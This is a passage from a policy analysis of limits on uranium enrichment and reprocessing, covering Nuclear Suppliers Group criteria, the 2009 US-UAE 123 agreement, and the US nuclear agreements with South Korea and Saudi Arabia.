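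The ban was poorly suited to the Khan case, because Khan's customers bought from smugglers and Malaysia was not in the NSG. *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) found that no NSG member had ever completed a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state that lacked it. At least one member had come close. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011) recounts that Russia's atomic energy minister secretly agreed in 1995 to provide Iran with a centrifuge plant, and that Russia limited its cooperation only after American pressure. A written ban would have given Washington firmer grounds for objecting.

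The idea also predated the exposure of Khan's network. According to Viski, American officials first raised it in 2001, after Russia used a safety exception in the NSG's rules to send 57 tons of reactor fuel to India. They feared that a supplier might stretch the rules in the same way to export something more sensitive.

### Who stood on each side of the line

Bush did not define "full-scale", so the position of several countries was open to argument.

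| Situation | Countries | Could they buy under the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold enrichment commercially | United States, Russia, France, Britain, Germany, Netherlands | Yes |
| Enriched mainly for their own reactors | China, Japan | Probably |
| Had small or unfinished plants | Argentina, Brazil, Iran | Doubtful |
| Enriched outside the NPT | India, Pakistan | No, because an existing NSG rule required safeguards on all their nuclear material |
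| Exported uranium but had no plant | Australia, Canada | No |
| Had closed its plants | South Africa | No |
| Ran many reactors on imported enriched fuel | South Korea, Ukraine | No |

Read literally, the speech required a buyer to have both enrichment and reprocessing plants. That would have excluded Germany and the Netherlands, two of Urenco's three founders, a result Bush is very unlikely to have intended.

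The ban would have affected little of the world's nuclear electricity. Glaser estimated that about 80 percent came from countries that had enrichment plants or a share in Urenco or Eurodif. He named only South Korea and Ukraine as major users that had no plant and depended on imported enriched fuel. But the ban would have applied to most countries, including almost twenty that announced plans for their first reactors between 2006 and early 2009.

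### The G8's pause and the fuel partnership

Bush took the proposal to the Group of Eight (G8), the leading industrial powers, when he hosted their summit in June 2004. The leaders agreed only to a one-year pause. Their *G-8 Action Plan on Nonproliferation* (2004) called it "prudent not to inaugurate new initiatives" that would transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to "additional states" during that year. Transfers among existing holders could continue, and Urenco's centrifuges later went to France and the United States. The leaders also changed the fuel promise, offering access at market conditions to all states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, and did not mention renunciation.

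The United States hoped to make the pause permanent, according to Reaching Critical Will (2004), a disarmament group. The G8 extended it in July 2005, and the United States asked for another year in 2006. A leaked 2006 U.S. State Department cable records that Canada wanted criteria for buyers and an exemption for transfers between G8 members, including itself. France and Italy also favoured criteria. In 2009 the G8 promised to apply the NSG's unfinished draft criteria as national policy for a year, and renewed the promise in June 2010, as The Hindu reported.

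In 2006, the Bush administration launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. The plan divided countries into "fuel-cycle states", which would make fuel, and "reactor states", which would use it. Suppliers would in effect lease the fuel, delivering it fresh and taking it back after use for reprocessing or disposal. Customers would then need no enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own and would not have to dispose of their nuclear waste.

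McGoldrick thought taking back spent fuel could be a strong incentive, since small countries have great trouble finding a place to bury it. But the United States could not offer this. By 2011 only Russia had offered to take back spent fuel, and no country had shown that it was able and willing to store or bury foreign spent fuel that it had not originally exported.

The partnership had 21 members by early 2009, among them Ghana, Senegal and Jordan. By then the administration had softened its terms. A customer that had no enrichment or reprocessing plant at the time could use the new fuel guarantees without renouncing anything. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Failure of GNEP strategy* (2008) argues that the plan failed because of Canada, which joined but apparently secured an arrangement that would let it build an enrichment plant. The Obama administration cancelled the domestic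 reprocessing programme in 2009, and the partnership continued under another name as a discussion forum.

### Seven years of bargaining

The NSG makes decisions by consensus, so any member could block Bush's proposed ban, and most members disliked it from the start. France proposed criteria for buyers in 2004, and a Canadian draft became the working text. Arms Control Today's *No Consensus on Nuclear Supply Rules* described the ban as "essentially dead" after the group's meeting in June 2005. At that meeting, the group also rejected the proposal to require an Additional Protocol for all nuclear trade. Argentina and Brazil opposed it because they had no Protocol. France and Russia opposed it because they wanted to sell to India, which at the time had refused to negotiate one.

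The Canadian draft divided the criteria into two groups. A buyer had to meet all the "objective" ones, such as compliance with its safeguards agreement. The seller only had to consider the "subjective" ones, such as whether enrichment made economic sense for the buyer.

The United States insisted on a ban until the spring of 2008, when it accepted criteria for sales but asked for three more. Suppliers would sell enrichment plants only as black boxes that the buyer could not copy. They would consider whether a sale might lead neighbouring countries to want the same technology. They would also refuse to sell to countries that had already promised to do without it. This last criterion was aimed at North and South Korea, which had made that promise in their joint declaration of 1992.

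Canada objected most strongly to the black-box rule, because it wanted to be able to buy centrifuges and improve them until it could compete on the world market. It had a clear commercial motive, since enriching the uranium for one kilogram of reactor fuel adds roughly $775 to its value at $125 per separative work unit, the price Glaser uses. Spain and Switzerland were also uneasy, because they would want access to the technology if they ever joined Urenco. The United States and Canada eventually agreed to limit the rule to existing technologies. The United States also dropped the criterion aimed at the Koreas after South Korea objected.

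By November 2008 the group had a draft known as the "clean text", but Turkey and South Africa still blocked it. Turkey feared that suppliers would refuse to sell to it because of its unstable neighbours, but it eventually gave way, leaving South Africa as the last holdout. South Africa would accept no condition beyond membership of the NPT and pointed out that the Additional Protocol is voluntary. McGoldrick found this surprising from a member of the NSG, whose founders created the group because they thought the treaty's conditions were too weak.

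### The criteria of 2011

The NSG reached agreement at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011. Under the guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient meets at least six criteria:

1. It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
2. It is not in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to any report before the IAEA's Board, and the Board is not demanding further steps from it.
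3. It has the export controls that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires.
4. It has assured the supplier that it will not use the technology for explosives or pass it on, and that safeguards will apply.
5. It protects its nuclear plants to international standards.
6. It has committed itself to international safety standards and conventions.

A separate paragraph, reproduced by the Turkish research institute EDAM (2012), requires the recipient to have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", to be implementing suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. The exception was written for Argentina and Brazil, which have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1991 through a joint agency, ABACC.

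Viski reads "pending this" as allowing sales to the two countries for now while expecting them to adopt the Protocol eventually. ABACC announced within days that the NSG had recognised its system as an alternative to the Protocol. The difference matters because the main purpose of the Protocol is to look for undeclared sites, which ABACC has no right to do. Suppliers can decide which reading to follow.

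Under the black-box rule, suppliers should avoid transferring the know-how to design and manufacture the equipment, and buyers should accept terms that do not "permit or enable replication" of the plant. The rule applies to technologies that were producing enriched uranium on a significant scale by 31 December 2008, including centrifuges. Members developing newer technologies can agree on other arrangements after consulting the group. McGoldrick mentions an Australian laser process, SILEX, that would be hard to put in a black box because its operators have to tend the lasers constantly. An older rule still forbids buyers from enriching uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

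The final text kept little of the subjective criteria. Suppliers may consider "any relevant factors" at their own discretion, so each government can weigh regional stability or ignore it. In 2005 the United States had proposed disqualifying any country to which several NSG members had refused dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. A dozen suppliers had by then refused Iran such goods a total of 45 times. Under the final text, refusals by more than one member are a reason for particular restraint but do not disqualify the buyer.

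The Carnegie Endowment called the result a "patchwork compromise". The rules are non-binding, and Viski notes they carry no formal penalty. Within months, France's foreign minister said the rules would not stop his country from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to India, which is outside the NPT and fails the first criterion. The guidelines still contain the Additional Protocol condition, according to the Arms Control Association, although the US agreement with Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 departs from it.

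### A second class of treaty members

Critics of Bush's proposal objected that a cutoff date would divide the NPT's members into two classes. Germany could keep buying centrifuges because it had built a plant before the cutoff, while Canada, with an equally good record, could not buy them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, had objected to the fuel banks on similar grounds. According to McGoldrick, it insisted at the treaty's 2010 review conference that the final document contain no language restricting nuclear transfers. Bruno Pellaud, who chaired the IAEA's expert group, wrote in the IAEA's bulletin in 2005 that most states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to accept more restrictions.

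The NPT's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states is a precedent for dividing states by date, but the states it excluded accepted it when they joined the treaty and received promises in return. The 2004 limit would have been set by 40 exporting states, most of whose customers had no vote.

A better defence of Bush's proposed ban is that refusing to sell a technology does not take away anyone's right to build it. Canada, for example, could still have developed its own centrifuges. American officials weakened this defence by denying the right itself. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told an NPT meeting in 2004 that the treaty "provides no right" to such technologies. McGoldrick calls this perhaps the most provocative of the American statements that inflamed the dispute. Article IV of the treaty also obliges members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange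 of nuclear technology, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on sales to customers who have broken no rule.

The objection carried more weight because the Netherlands supported it, even though the proposal favoured the Netherlands as an existing holder. The Dutch argued that suppliers should refuse only states that had behaved badly. Some supporters of tighter controls also saw the danger. Sokolski (2004), in *President Bush's Global Nonproliferation Policy*, urged the administration to close loopholes in as country-neutral a way as possible.

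The 2011 criteria largely answer the objection on paper, because any NPT member can satisfy them through its own conduct. The black-box rule is also less discriminatory than it looks, since Urenco supplies the United States and France on the same terms. In practice, a newcomer still depends on the few companies that can sell it a plant, and their governments can block the sale for almost any reason.

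### Claims made before the line closed

Announcing a cut-off in advance can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent, because a government with no particular interest in enrichment may try to qualify as a holder while it still can.

Canada, the best-documented case, had no enrichment plant but spent years in the G8, the NSG and the fuel partnership defending its option to have one. It never built one, and the WISE Uranium Project's *New Uranium Conversion/Enrichment and Nuclear Fuel Plant Projects*, updated in April 2026, lists no Canadian project. Australia's government ordered a review in 2006 that considered enrichment, and South Africa included enrichment in its 2008 nuclear energy policy. Neither country built a plant. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would revive its old plant at Pilcaniyeu and restarted small-scale enrichment there in 2015.

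Argentina is therefore the only one of the four that went on to enrich uranium, and it used technology it had developed in the 1980s. The timing of these announcements fits the objection, but it is weak evidence that the proposal caused them, because uranium prices and interest in nuclear power were rising in the same years. Brazil also opened a plant in 2006, but had planned it well before Bush's speech.

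The proposal's wording gave states little reason to rush to build plants. Only a working plant would have counted, and Glaser found that a centrifuge programme takes 15 to 20 years to get from first research to a pilot plant, so a country starting in 2004 could not have finished before the rule took effect. It could still hope to negotiate an exemption, as Canada did. The proposal seems to have prompted more diplomatic claims than plants, and those claims helped to defeat it. McGoldrick wrote in 2011 that very few states without enrichment or reprocessing had shown any real interest in acquiring either, so the United States had spent years in a dispute over sales that few states wanted.

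### What export limits can do about home-built and smuggled centrifuges

Defenders of export limits reply that the limits, fair or not, slowed the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. The best evidence comes from the 1970s, when exporters were negotiating to supply the technologies to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, none of which had a commercial need for them, according to McGoldrick. Under American pressure, France and Germany stopped exporting reprocessing plants in 1976 and 1977, and the suppliers published their first joint guidelines in 1978. South Korea and Taiwan never completed full-scale plants, though direct American pressure on both governments probably mattered at least as much as the export limits.

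Since then, every newcomer to enrichment has used its own engineers, smugglers or both. Export limits are less effective against these routes. Glaser found that outside help apparently shortened the research phase of a centrifuge programme by only a few years, so denying it may delay a determined country by no more than that. Buying a complete plant openly would presumably save much more time, which is the main argument for continuing to block such sales.

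The delay may also be shrinking. Glaser points out that ordinary industry increasingly uses the manufacturing methods that centrifuges require, and that modern machine tools and software do work that once took rare skills. Less than a year after the NSG's members counted those 45 refusals, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

Stopping smuggling requires wider controls than a ban on selling whole plants. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the NSG added a list of dual-use goods to its controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004 after Bush had called for such a measure, obliges every state to control exports, including states outside the NSG such as Malaysia. Under the Additional Protocol, states must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. None of these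 controls works without information about who is buying what. American and British intelligence officers had spent several years penetrating Khan's network before the *BBC China* sailed.

A country that makes its own centrifuges can avoid most of these controls, and a hidden plant would be very hard for inspectors to find. Glaser therefore concluded that a division between suppliers and customers can last only if the customers broadly support it.

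## The 2009 UAE agreement and attempts to repeat it

While the Nuclear Suppliers Group was still debating who could buy enrichment technology, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered to do without it. In May 2009 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in which it promised neither to enrich uranium nor to reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It was the first country to accept this obligation in such an agreement with the United States. American officials hoped that others would follow, but by September 2026 only Taiwan had.

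### What a 123 agreement requires

A country needs a 123 agreement before American companies can sell it reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025). The agreement is a framework that commits neither government to a sale, and US regulators still have to license the exports.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions. The State Department went through them one by one in its assessment of the UAE agreement, which accompanies the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). In simplified form, they are:

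1. Safeguards apply to everything the United States supplies, and to any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, for as long as the partner has it.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities.
3. The partner uses nothing it receives for explosives or any military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its goods back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
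5. The partner passes nothing on without US consent.
6. The partner protects the material physically.
7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess the material without US approval.
8. The United States approves in advance where the partner stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. If the United States supplies sensitive technology, such as enrichment know-how, the same conditions apply to whatever the partner makes with it.

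Congress then reviews the agreement for 90 days, 30 in committee and 60 in both houses. Only days of "continuous session" count, so the UAE review ran from 21 May to 17 October 2009. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of both houses to block an agreement. The president can exempt an agreement from a condition, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement, as the Arms Control Association explains.

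Only the seventh condition deals with enrichment by the partner, and it leaves a large gap. The statute, as published by GovInfo, the US government's document archive, covers only material that the United States supplied and material "used in or produced through the use of" what it supplied. If a partner buys an American reactor, for example, it needs American approval to reprocess any fuel that has been in that reactor, wherever the uranium came from.

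Enrichment, however, happens before the uranium reaches the reactor. If the partner mines its own uranium, or imports it from Kazakhstan, and enriches it in centrifuges of its own design, it has used nothing American and needs no American permission. As the condition is worded, the partner could then load the enriched uranium into the American reactor. The law therefore restricts reprocessing much more than enrichment, and the United States can approve even reprocessing in advance, as it did for Japan's spent fuel.

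### The text of the UAE agreement

The Bush administration signed a first version of the agreement on 15 January 2009, five days before leaving office. The Obama administration and the UAE then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE already had a policy of forgoing both, but no legal obligation to the United States to do so.

That ban is in Article 7, under which the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The term covers enrichment and reprocessing plants, as well as plants that produce heavy water or plutonium fuel. The UAE also may not engage in activities there "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing. The article applies to uranium of any origin, which closes the gap in the statute. The words "relating to" seem broad enough to cover research, which Iran had insisted on continuing when Russia offered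 it a joint venture in 2006. But the ban applies only within the UAE's territory, so it would not prevent the UAE from buying a share of an enrichment plant abroad, as Eurodif's foreign partners did.

Under Article 13, if the UAE materially violates the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for anything it takes back, and try to give the UAE time to correct a breach that was not deliberate. The statute's right of return applies only after a nuclear test or the end of safeguards, so Article 13 lets Washington act much earlier. But it does not let Washington close an enrichment plant, and the UAE could keep one if it was prepared to lose American supplies.

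The agreement lasts 30 years, until December 2039, but the ban can last longer. Article 17 keeps it in force as long as any material, equipment or components covered by the agreement remain in the country and are still usable. A country with American parts in its reactors would probably remain bound as long as those reactors run.

Under Article 12, nothing in the agreement affects either country's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The UAE therefore kept any right it had under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to enrich uranium, but promised not to use it. This wording let both governments avoid arguing over whether the treaty grants such a right.

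An "agreed minute", part of the agreement, adds the inspection terms. The United States would not license any exports until the UAE had brought the Additional Protocol into force, which it did on 20 December 2010. This condition was another first for an agreement of this type. The UAE also had to give up its Small Quantities Protocol, an arrangement that suspends most inspection procedures in countries with almost no nuclear material. If the IAEA ever stopped applying safeguards, American inspectors could take over much of its work.

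In return, the United States promised that it "shall endeavor" to take the steps needed for a reliable fuel supply, which obliges it only to try. It made a more concrete concession on spent fuel, which the UAE may send to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing without asking Washington each time. Any plutonium recovered can return to the UAE only with American consent. The UAE had asked for the right to send spent fuel abroad because giving up reprocessing left it with few ways to deal with its waste. The United States also benefited because the plutonium in the spent fuel would leave the Middle East.

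In the last part of the minute, the United States confirms that its terms for the UAE will be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. A 1981 US agreement with Egypt contains a similar clause. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement to restore equality.

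Lovering (2026) writes in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* that the UAE accepted its terms on the understanding that no neighbour would get a more lenient agreement. However, the UAE agreement's text does not forbid a more lenient deal for a neighbour. If one were signed, the UAE's own terms would not improve automatically, because Article 14 allows amendments only by mutual consent. The text does give the UAE a strong political claim and a right to consultation, which the US agreement with Saudi Arabia may now test.

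### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE had renounced enrichment before the United States made it an obligation. In its 2008 policy paper on nuclear energy, the government gave up domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term supply from abroad. It hoped to create a "new model" that would let countries without nuclear weapons develop nuclear power with full international support. In October 2009 it also banned both activities in Federal Law 6. The American negotiators therefore made an existing policy binding, which is much easier than extracting a concession from a reluctant government.

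The UAE wanted reactors quickly. Officials expected electricity demand to grow by 9 percent a year, requiring 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. They thought that the country would run short of natural gas, that burning oil would reduce export revenue, and that solar and wind would meet only 6 or 7 percent of peak demand by 2020.

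The UAE also gave up little that it could have used soon. The State Department found that the country had "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in the nuclear field, and Glaser estimates that a centrifuge programme takes 15 to 20 years to reach even a pilot plant. An attempt to build a centrifuge plant would have alarmed the suppliers the UAE depended on for reactors.

The UAE also had reputational and military reasons to renounce enrichment. Khan's network had used a front company in Dubai, and some members of Congress wanted the UAE to tighten its controls on trade with Iran before any nuclear agreement took effect. In 2007 and 2008, the Bush administration had also notified Congress of potential arms sales to the UAE worth more than $19.4 billion. The UAE bought its air defences from the United States and faced Iran across the Gulf, so it had good reason to keep Washington's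 confidence.

The most direct benefit was access to technology. Lovering argues that the UAE needed an American agreement only because it bought South Korean reactors, whose design derives from American technology and which South Korea could not re-export without US consent. But the UAE signed in May 2009, before it had chosen those reactors in a tender that ended late that year. At the time, the agreement kept American and Korean bidders in the competition. The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) won the contract for four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, and South Korea's export bank agreed to lend $10 billion.

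Barakah now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. All its fuel comes from abroad. In 2012 the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, which developed the plant, signed six supply contracts that it valued at about $3 billion and expected to cover 15 years of operation. Three of the six companies, Urenco, France's Areva and Russia's Tenex, were to enrich the uranium, and a KEPCO subsidiary was to make it into fuel assemblies. Spreading enrichment over three suppliers protected the UAE against a cut-off, though it began with only one maker of finished fuel.

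On the figures used earlier, a domestic enrichment plant sized for four large reactors could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 100 bombs a year. Given its 2008 policy, the UAE might never have built such a plant, but without the renunciation a later government would have had a plausible civilian reason to do so.

### Taiwan, Jordan and Vietnam

President Obama told Congress that the agreement had "the potential to serve as a model for other countries in the region". The UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009), a statement issued the day the UAE signed, went further and described the country's approach as a "global gold standard". The phrase remained in use. Strictly, it refers to the permanent renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing, although members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol.

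Taiwan accepted a binding ban in an agreement that took effect in 2014 and replaced an older one. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security and had twice stopped work relevant to nuclear weapons under American pressure, in the 1970s and in 1988. The ban mostly confirmed a restriction Taiwan already observed, so its acceptance is little evidence of whether an independent-minded newcomer would accept the same terms.

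Jordan was a better test of whether the UAE agreement could be repeated. In 2008 Jordan, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed non-binding memoranda of intent with the United States similar to the UAE's. When the United States asked Jordan to make the renunciation binding, it refused. Jordan hoped to mine its uranium deposits, and its officials objected to restrictions that went beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty and applied only to some countries. Jordan and the United States never concluded an agreement. In 2013 Jordan chose Russia to build two large reactors, but it dropped the project in 2018 because the two sides could not agree on financing.

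Vietnam obtained a compromise in its 2014 agreement, whose preamble says that it intends to rely on the international market for fuel services instead of acquiring sensitive technology. A preamble imposes no duty, so the United States could not end cooperation simply because Vietnam changed its mind. The United States would still have had its consent rights over material covered by the agreement, and building an enrichment plant would have conspicuously reversed Vietnam's stated intention.

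Saudi Arabia shows how quickly a non-binding intention can lapse. Its 2008 memorandum contained nearly the same statement as Vietnam's preamble, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). By 2019, the Saudi energy minister was saying that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment.

Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. This proportion makes the policy look worse than it was, because many of the other 24 date from before 2009 or involve partners that already had enrichment plants, such as China and Euratom. But the United States also failed to secure that commitment in its more recent agreements with Mexico, the Philippines and Singapore, none of which has shown much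 interest in enriching uranium.

### From a general rule to case-by-case negotiation

The UAE agreement was a second-best policy. Nephew (2026) recounts in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* that the United States first tried to stop the spread of enrichment through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After accepting in 2008 that the group would not adopt a ban, Washington turned to its own agreements, which did not require other exporters' consent.

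The United States then found that it needed its customers' consent to a renunciation, and few would give it. After an internal review, the Obama administration told Congress in January 2012 that it would decide partner by partner whether to seek one. This allowed it to conclude the agreement with Vietnam. But Nephew writes that nobody could tell which criteria the government applied, and that the approach looked discriminatory to some. The Saudis, as long-standing partners, saw no reason to accept a restriction that the United States had not imposed on others.

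American officials later stopped insisting on one half of the gold standard, the renunciation, but kept promoting the other, the Additional Protocol, as they had before 2009. Congress wrote a version of the Protocol policy into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. Section 1264 bars the executive from submitting the assessment that Congress needs for its review if the partner falls into certain categories of country without a Protocol. The executive can waive this rule by sending Congress a report, as the Trump administration did for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The renunciation never gained even this limited legal backing, and American negotiators could only ask for it.

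### Should every partner have to renounce enrichment?

Supporters of a universal rule argue that each exception makes the next harder to refuse. The Arms Control Association expects the Saudi agreement to erode non-proliferation norms and set a dangerous precedent. The argument is persuasive as an account of bargaining. A government that has to explain to its parliament why it gave up a right will ask why Vietnam did not have to give it up, and the UAE can formally make the same complaint under the equal-terms clause in its agreement. Exceptions may also weaken American objections to other suppliers' deals. Nephew asks whether Washington would be comfortable if China built an enrichment plant in Cuba with only Chinese safeguards.

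However, only two of 26 partners have met this standard, so it was hardly an established norm. The United States has followed an older practice more consistently. According to the Arms Control Association, it has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box. Vietnam's agreement was consistent with that practice, because it left out the promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing but didn't offer the technology for either. An exception that included an enrichment plant would be far more damaging, and the phrase "gold standard" tends to obscure the difference.

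Opponents of a universal rule argue that a modest agreement may restrain a partner more than a strict one it refuses to sign, because the partner can buy reactors elsewhere. Lovering counts more than 60 commercial reactors that the United States exported to 17 countries, many of them the buyer's first. Russia now dominates reactor exports, especially to newcomers, and neither Russia nor China asks its customers to renounce enrichment. If a country buys from Russia because American terms are too strict, the United States gets no renunciation and also loses the nine statutory conditions, including its say over spent fuel.

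It is less clear that American companies lose sales because of strict terms. Nephew thinks that generous Russian and Chinese financing explains at least part of those countries' success. India obtained very lenient terms in 2008, and the Bush administration predicted reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since. Vietnam has not bought an American reactor either. Jordan refused the American terms, but it ended up without a large reactor for financial reasons. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that relaxing the renunciation would do little for American exports unless the companies could also offer competitive prices and loans.

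A Russian reactor sale also does not necessarily bring a country closer to a bomb. Rosatom prefers contracts that include fuel for the reactor's whole life, which gives it a commercial reason to discourage customers from enriching uranium. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite their nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. But a long-term supply contract removes the economic reason for enrichment without forbidding it, and Iran enriched uranium for years while Russia was fuelling its power plant at Bushehr.

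American leverage has worked better on some technologies than on others. Lovering recounts that in 1978 the United States warned Argentina that it would end nuclear cooperation unless Argentina abandoned its plans for reprocessing, which Argentina eventually did. But Argentina developed its own enrichment technology in the following years, even though the United States was then a far more important supplier than it is now.

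The United States' remaining leverage depends partly on old American reactor designs. It could set terms for the UAE without selling it a reactor because the Korean reactor the UAE bought contained American technology. It has no such leverage over a country that buys a Russian reactor. A universal rule would therefore need the support of Russia and China. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 2005 could not agree even to require an Additional Protocol as a condition of all nuclear trade.

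## The South Korean and Saudi agreements: enrichment with US consent

South Korea and Saudi Arabia both declined to renounce enrichment, and the United States settled for a say in whether and how they enrich. In this fifth way of limiting latency, the partner keeps the option to enrich, and the supplier controls when and on what terms the partner can use it. Governments accept this more readily than renunciation because they give up nothing permanently. But the limit lasts only as long as the supplier wants it to, and in November 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its position on both countries.

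### South Korea's joint commission

South Korea runs more than twenty large reactors on enriched uranium, all of it imported. In its 1992 declaration with North Korea, it promised to forgo enrichment, but the North has since built enrichment plants. When South Korea's 1970s nuclear agreement with the United States came up for renewal, Seoul asked for advance permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Washington refused advance permission for enrichment, and the negotiators postponed the question by creating a joint commission to discuss it.

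The new agreement took effect in November 2015 and lasts 20 years. South Korea may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to less than 20 percent if the two governments consult in the commission and then agree in writing. US law already required American consent for this. The commission gave South Korea a standing forum for requesting that consent, and the agreement's wording implied that the United States might eventually grant it.

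Washington opposed South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for ten years. Trump reversed that position in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. In a joint statement that month, the United States supported the process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the limits of the 2015 agreement and US law. The statement was a political commitment, and the agreement still requires written US consent. The statement also backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, whose fuel would need a separate legal basis because 123 agreements forbid military use.

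By September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme. The Association reports that the programme will not include American technology, so South Korea would have to develop its own centrifuges or buy them from another supplier.

The size of the plant will matter more than the 20 percent ceiling. On the ideal figures used earlier, supplying twenty large reactors takes about 2.5 million SWU a year. Once its cascades were rearranged, a plant of that capacity could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about 17 hours. A much smaller plant would be safer but would leave South Korea importing most of its fuel. The plant's weapons potential is a concern because polls regularly find that most South Koreans favour a national nuclear arsenal.

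South Korea accepts the Additional Protocol, which has already proved useful there. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under the Protocol, the government told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 0.2 grams, but some of it was enriched to 77 percent.

### What the Saudi agreement allows

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade, mostly over Saudi Arabia's refusal to renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026 and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it two days later. Congress received it on 24 August and published it as House Document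 119-191.

Under the text, as the Arms Control Association sets it out, Saudi Arabia would have to go through several steps before it could enrich uranium covered by the agreement:

1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. It examines whether enrichment could be commercially feasible in both countries, and which technologies American developers might demonstrate at home and later deploy in Saudi Arabia. It also has to consider proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards.
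2. After the study, the governments consult on transferring sensitive facilities or technology and on the domestic approvals each would need.
3. Enrichment can go ahead only if both governments agree in writing. They must also work out the "arrangements and procedures" for it.
4. A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. Going up to 20 percent would require a second joint study, on the more highly enriched fuel that some advanced reactors use.

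Menton points out that the Saudi agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. It does not authorise the transfer of restricted data, the legal category for the most sensitive nuclear information, which Menton presumes includes enrichment technology. Saudi Arabia also needs American approval to reprocess spent fuel.

Trump has gone further and written that "There will be no enrichment of material!", but he can guarantee that only while he is in office. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the two-year study will end in December 2028, a few weeks before his term does, so the decision will almost certainly fall to the next president. Written consent can come only after the study is complete, but the quoted text does not require a favourable finding, so the next president could agree or refuse whatever the study concludes. Refusing after a favourable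 study would be awkward, because Saudi Arabia would have followed the agreed procedure and received nothing.

The economic case for a Saudi plant looks weak. The kingdom plans two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each at Duwaiheen, near its borders with Qatar and the UAE. They would need about 350,000 SWU a year, worth roughly $44 million at the $125 per SWU that Glaser used. In a joint report, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged some of the country's known uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Saudi Arabia says it also wants to export fuel, but it would then compete with companies that already have customers and much larger plants.

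Even a plant sized to fuel two reactors could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about five days from natural uranium, or about one day from LEU, once its operators had rearranged the cascades. The 5 percent enrichment limit does little to prevent this. The two governments would have to set limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks, like those in the 2015 Iran deal, in the arrangements they have yet to negotiate.

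### The side letters and the press reports

Two side letters on carrying out the agreement remain classified, although Congress has received them. Much of the public information about a Saudi enrichment plant comes from press reports, and the letters may contain the details.

According to some of these reports, the United States would build and run the plant as a black box if the study supports enrichment. The agreement itself contains no such terms, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that opposes the deal. It is also unclear whose machines the plant would use. Urenco could not send its centrifuges to Saudi Arabia unless its three founding governments agreed, and an American design might still need years of development.

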